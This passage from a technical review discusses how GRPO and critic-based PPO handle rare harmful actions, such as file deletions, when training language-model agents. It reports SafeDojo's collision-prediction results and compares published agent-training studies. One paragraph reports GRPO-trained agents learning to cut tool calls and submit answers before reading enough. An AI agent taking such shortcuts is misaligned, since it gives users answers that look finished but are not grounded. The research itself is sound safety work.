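$$\hat A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma_r} - \mu\,\frac{c_i - \bar c}{\sigma_c}$$

leaving out a small constant that prevents division by zero. The code raises μ when the group's average cost exceeds the budget and lowers it otherwise.

If cost is either 0 or 1 and none or all of the 16 attempts in a group do harm, every c_i equals the average and the cost term is zero for the whole group. If deletions occur in 1 of every 500 independent episodes, 97% of groups contain none and so provide no information about which actions are dangerous. When a group contains one deletion, that attempt gets a cost advantage of 3.9 and the others get −0.26. All 6,000 tokens of the harmful attempt get the same penalty, including those before the mistake.

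A cost critic can apply what it learned from an earlier deletion to batches that contain none. If the agent writes a wrong path and the episode happens to end safely, a good critic still penalises the path, whereas GRPO on observed harm counts the episode as harmless.

SafeDojo partly avoids the problem because it bases costs on predicted collisions rather than observed ones. A separate network predicts the probability of contact at each of the next eight control steps, and an attempt's cost is the average of its 16 highest predictions. Attempts without a collision can therefore still have different costs. SafeDojo has no value critic, but it still relies on a learned prediction of harm, and the network that makes it resembles the fixed-window critic described above. Standardising can also make the difference between predicted risks of 0.001 and 0.002 count as much as a real collision.

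In the main simulated test, SafeDojo's robot completed 53.25% of tasks without a collision, compared with 45.00% for the best competing method. When obstacles stood in places not used in training, the figures were 49.62% and 49.50%. On one task, removing the contact predictor cut safe completions from 48% to 38%. Changing the starting value of μ had a larger effect, with safe completions of 38% at 0.1, 58% at 0.2 and 26% at 0.6. The starting value mattered this much because training lasted only 20 to 100 updates, which gave μ little time to adjust.

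The contact predictor also had many examples of harm to learn from, because half of the 1,500 stored episodes for each task suite contained a collision. If an agent made a harmful deletion in 1 of every 500 attempts, collecting 750 such episodes would take about 375,000 attempts.

### PPO and GRPO in agent tasks

Published comparisons disagree about whether a reward critic helps language-model agents:

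| Comparison | Result | Feature of the setup |
|---|---|---|
| *Turn-PPO* | GRPO crashed in three of five settings | Includes Sokoban, where some mistakes are irreversible |
| The search agent that collapsed | Both failed, GRPO earlier | Used λ = 1, so there was probably little or no bootstrapping |
| Jiang and colleagues | About equal | Reports each run's best saved model, which hides late collapses |
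| *TRIAGE* | PPO ahead by 1.4 to 2.1 points | Only one run on the search task |
| *FOCUS* | Critic ahead or level overall | The critic also learned from extra continuations |

Part of the disagreement may come from late collapses, which some papers' scores don't reflect. In the *FOCUS* experiments, agents trained with GRPO made far fewer tool calls late in training on all three benchmarks. They often submitted an answer right after a summary, even when they needed to read more. The paper suggests that giving every part of an episode the same credit makes such early submissions easy to reinforce, but it doesn't test this directly.

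Critics also vary in quality. Yuan and colleagues got their large gain for PPO by changing only the critic's starting point and targets, on a kind of task where GRPO was already known to do well. SCALE, which changes how the critic assigns credit, likewise scored far above ordinary PPO. A weak PPO baseline is therefore poor evidence against critics in general. The experiments with FOCUS don't settle the question either, because they include no ordinary PPO agent on these benchmarks. Beechey and colleagues call credit for whole episodes "inevitably detrimental" in long interactions, but they ran no GRPO agent for comparison.

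All these comparisons concern task success. Success usually varies within a group, so GRPO has different outcomes to compare, even if its fixed baseline adds noise after a failed search. The comparisons provide little evidence about whether GRPO could learn to avoid rare harm.

A developer could use different methods for reward and cost, with group comparisons for reward, where outcomes vary, and a critic trained on observed harm for cost. The two advantages would need a common scale, because dividing only the reward by its group's standard deviation would change the meaning of μ from one group to the next. No published work seems to have tested this combination in a language-model agent.
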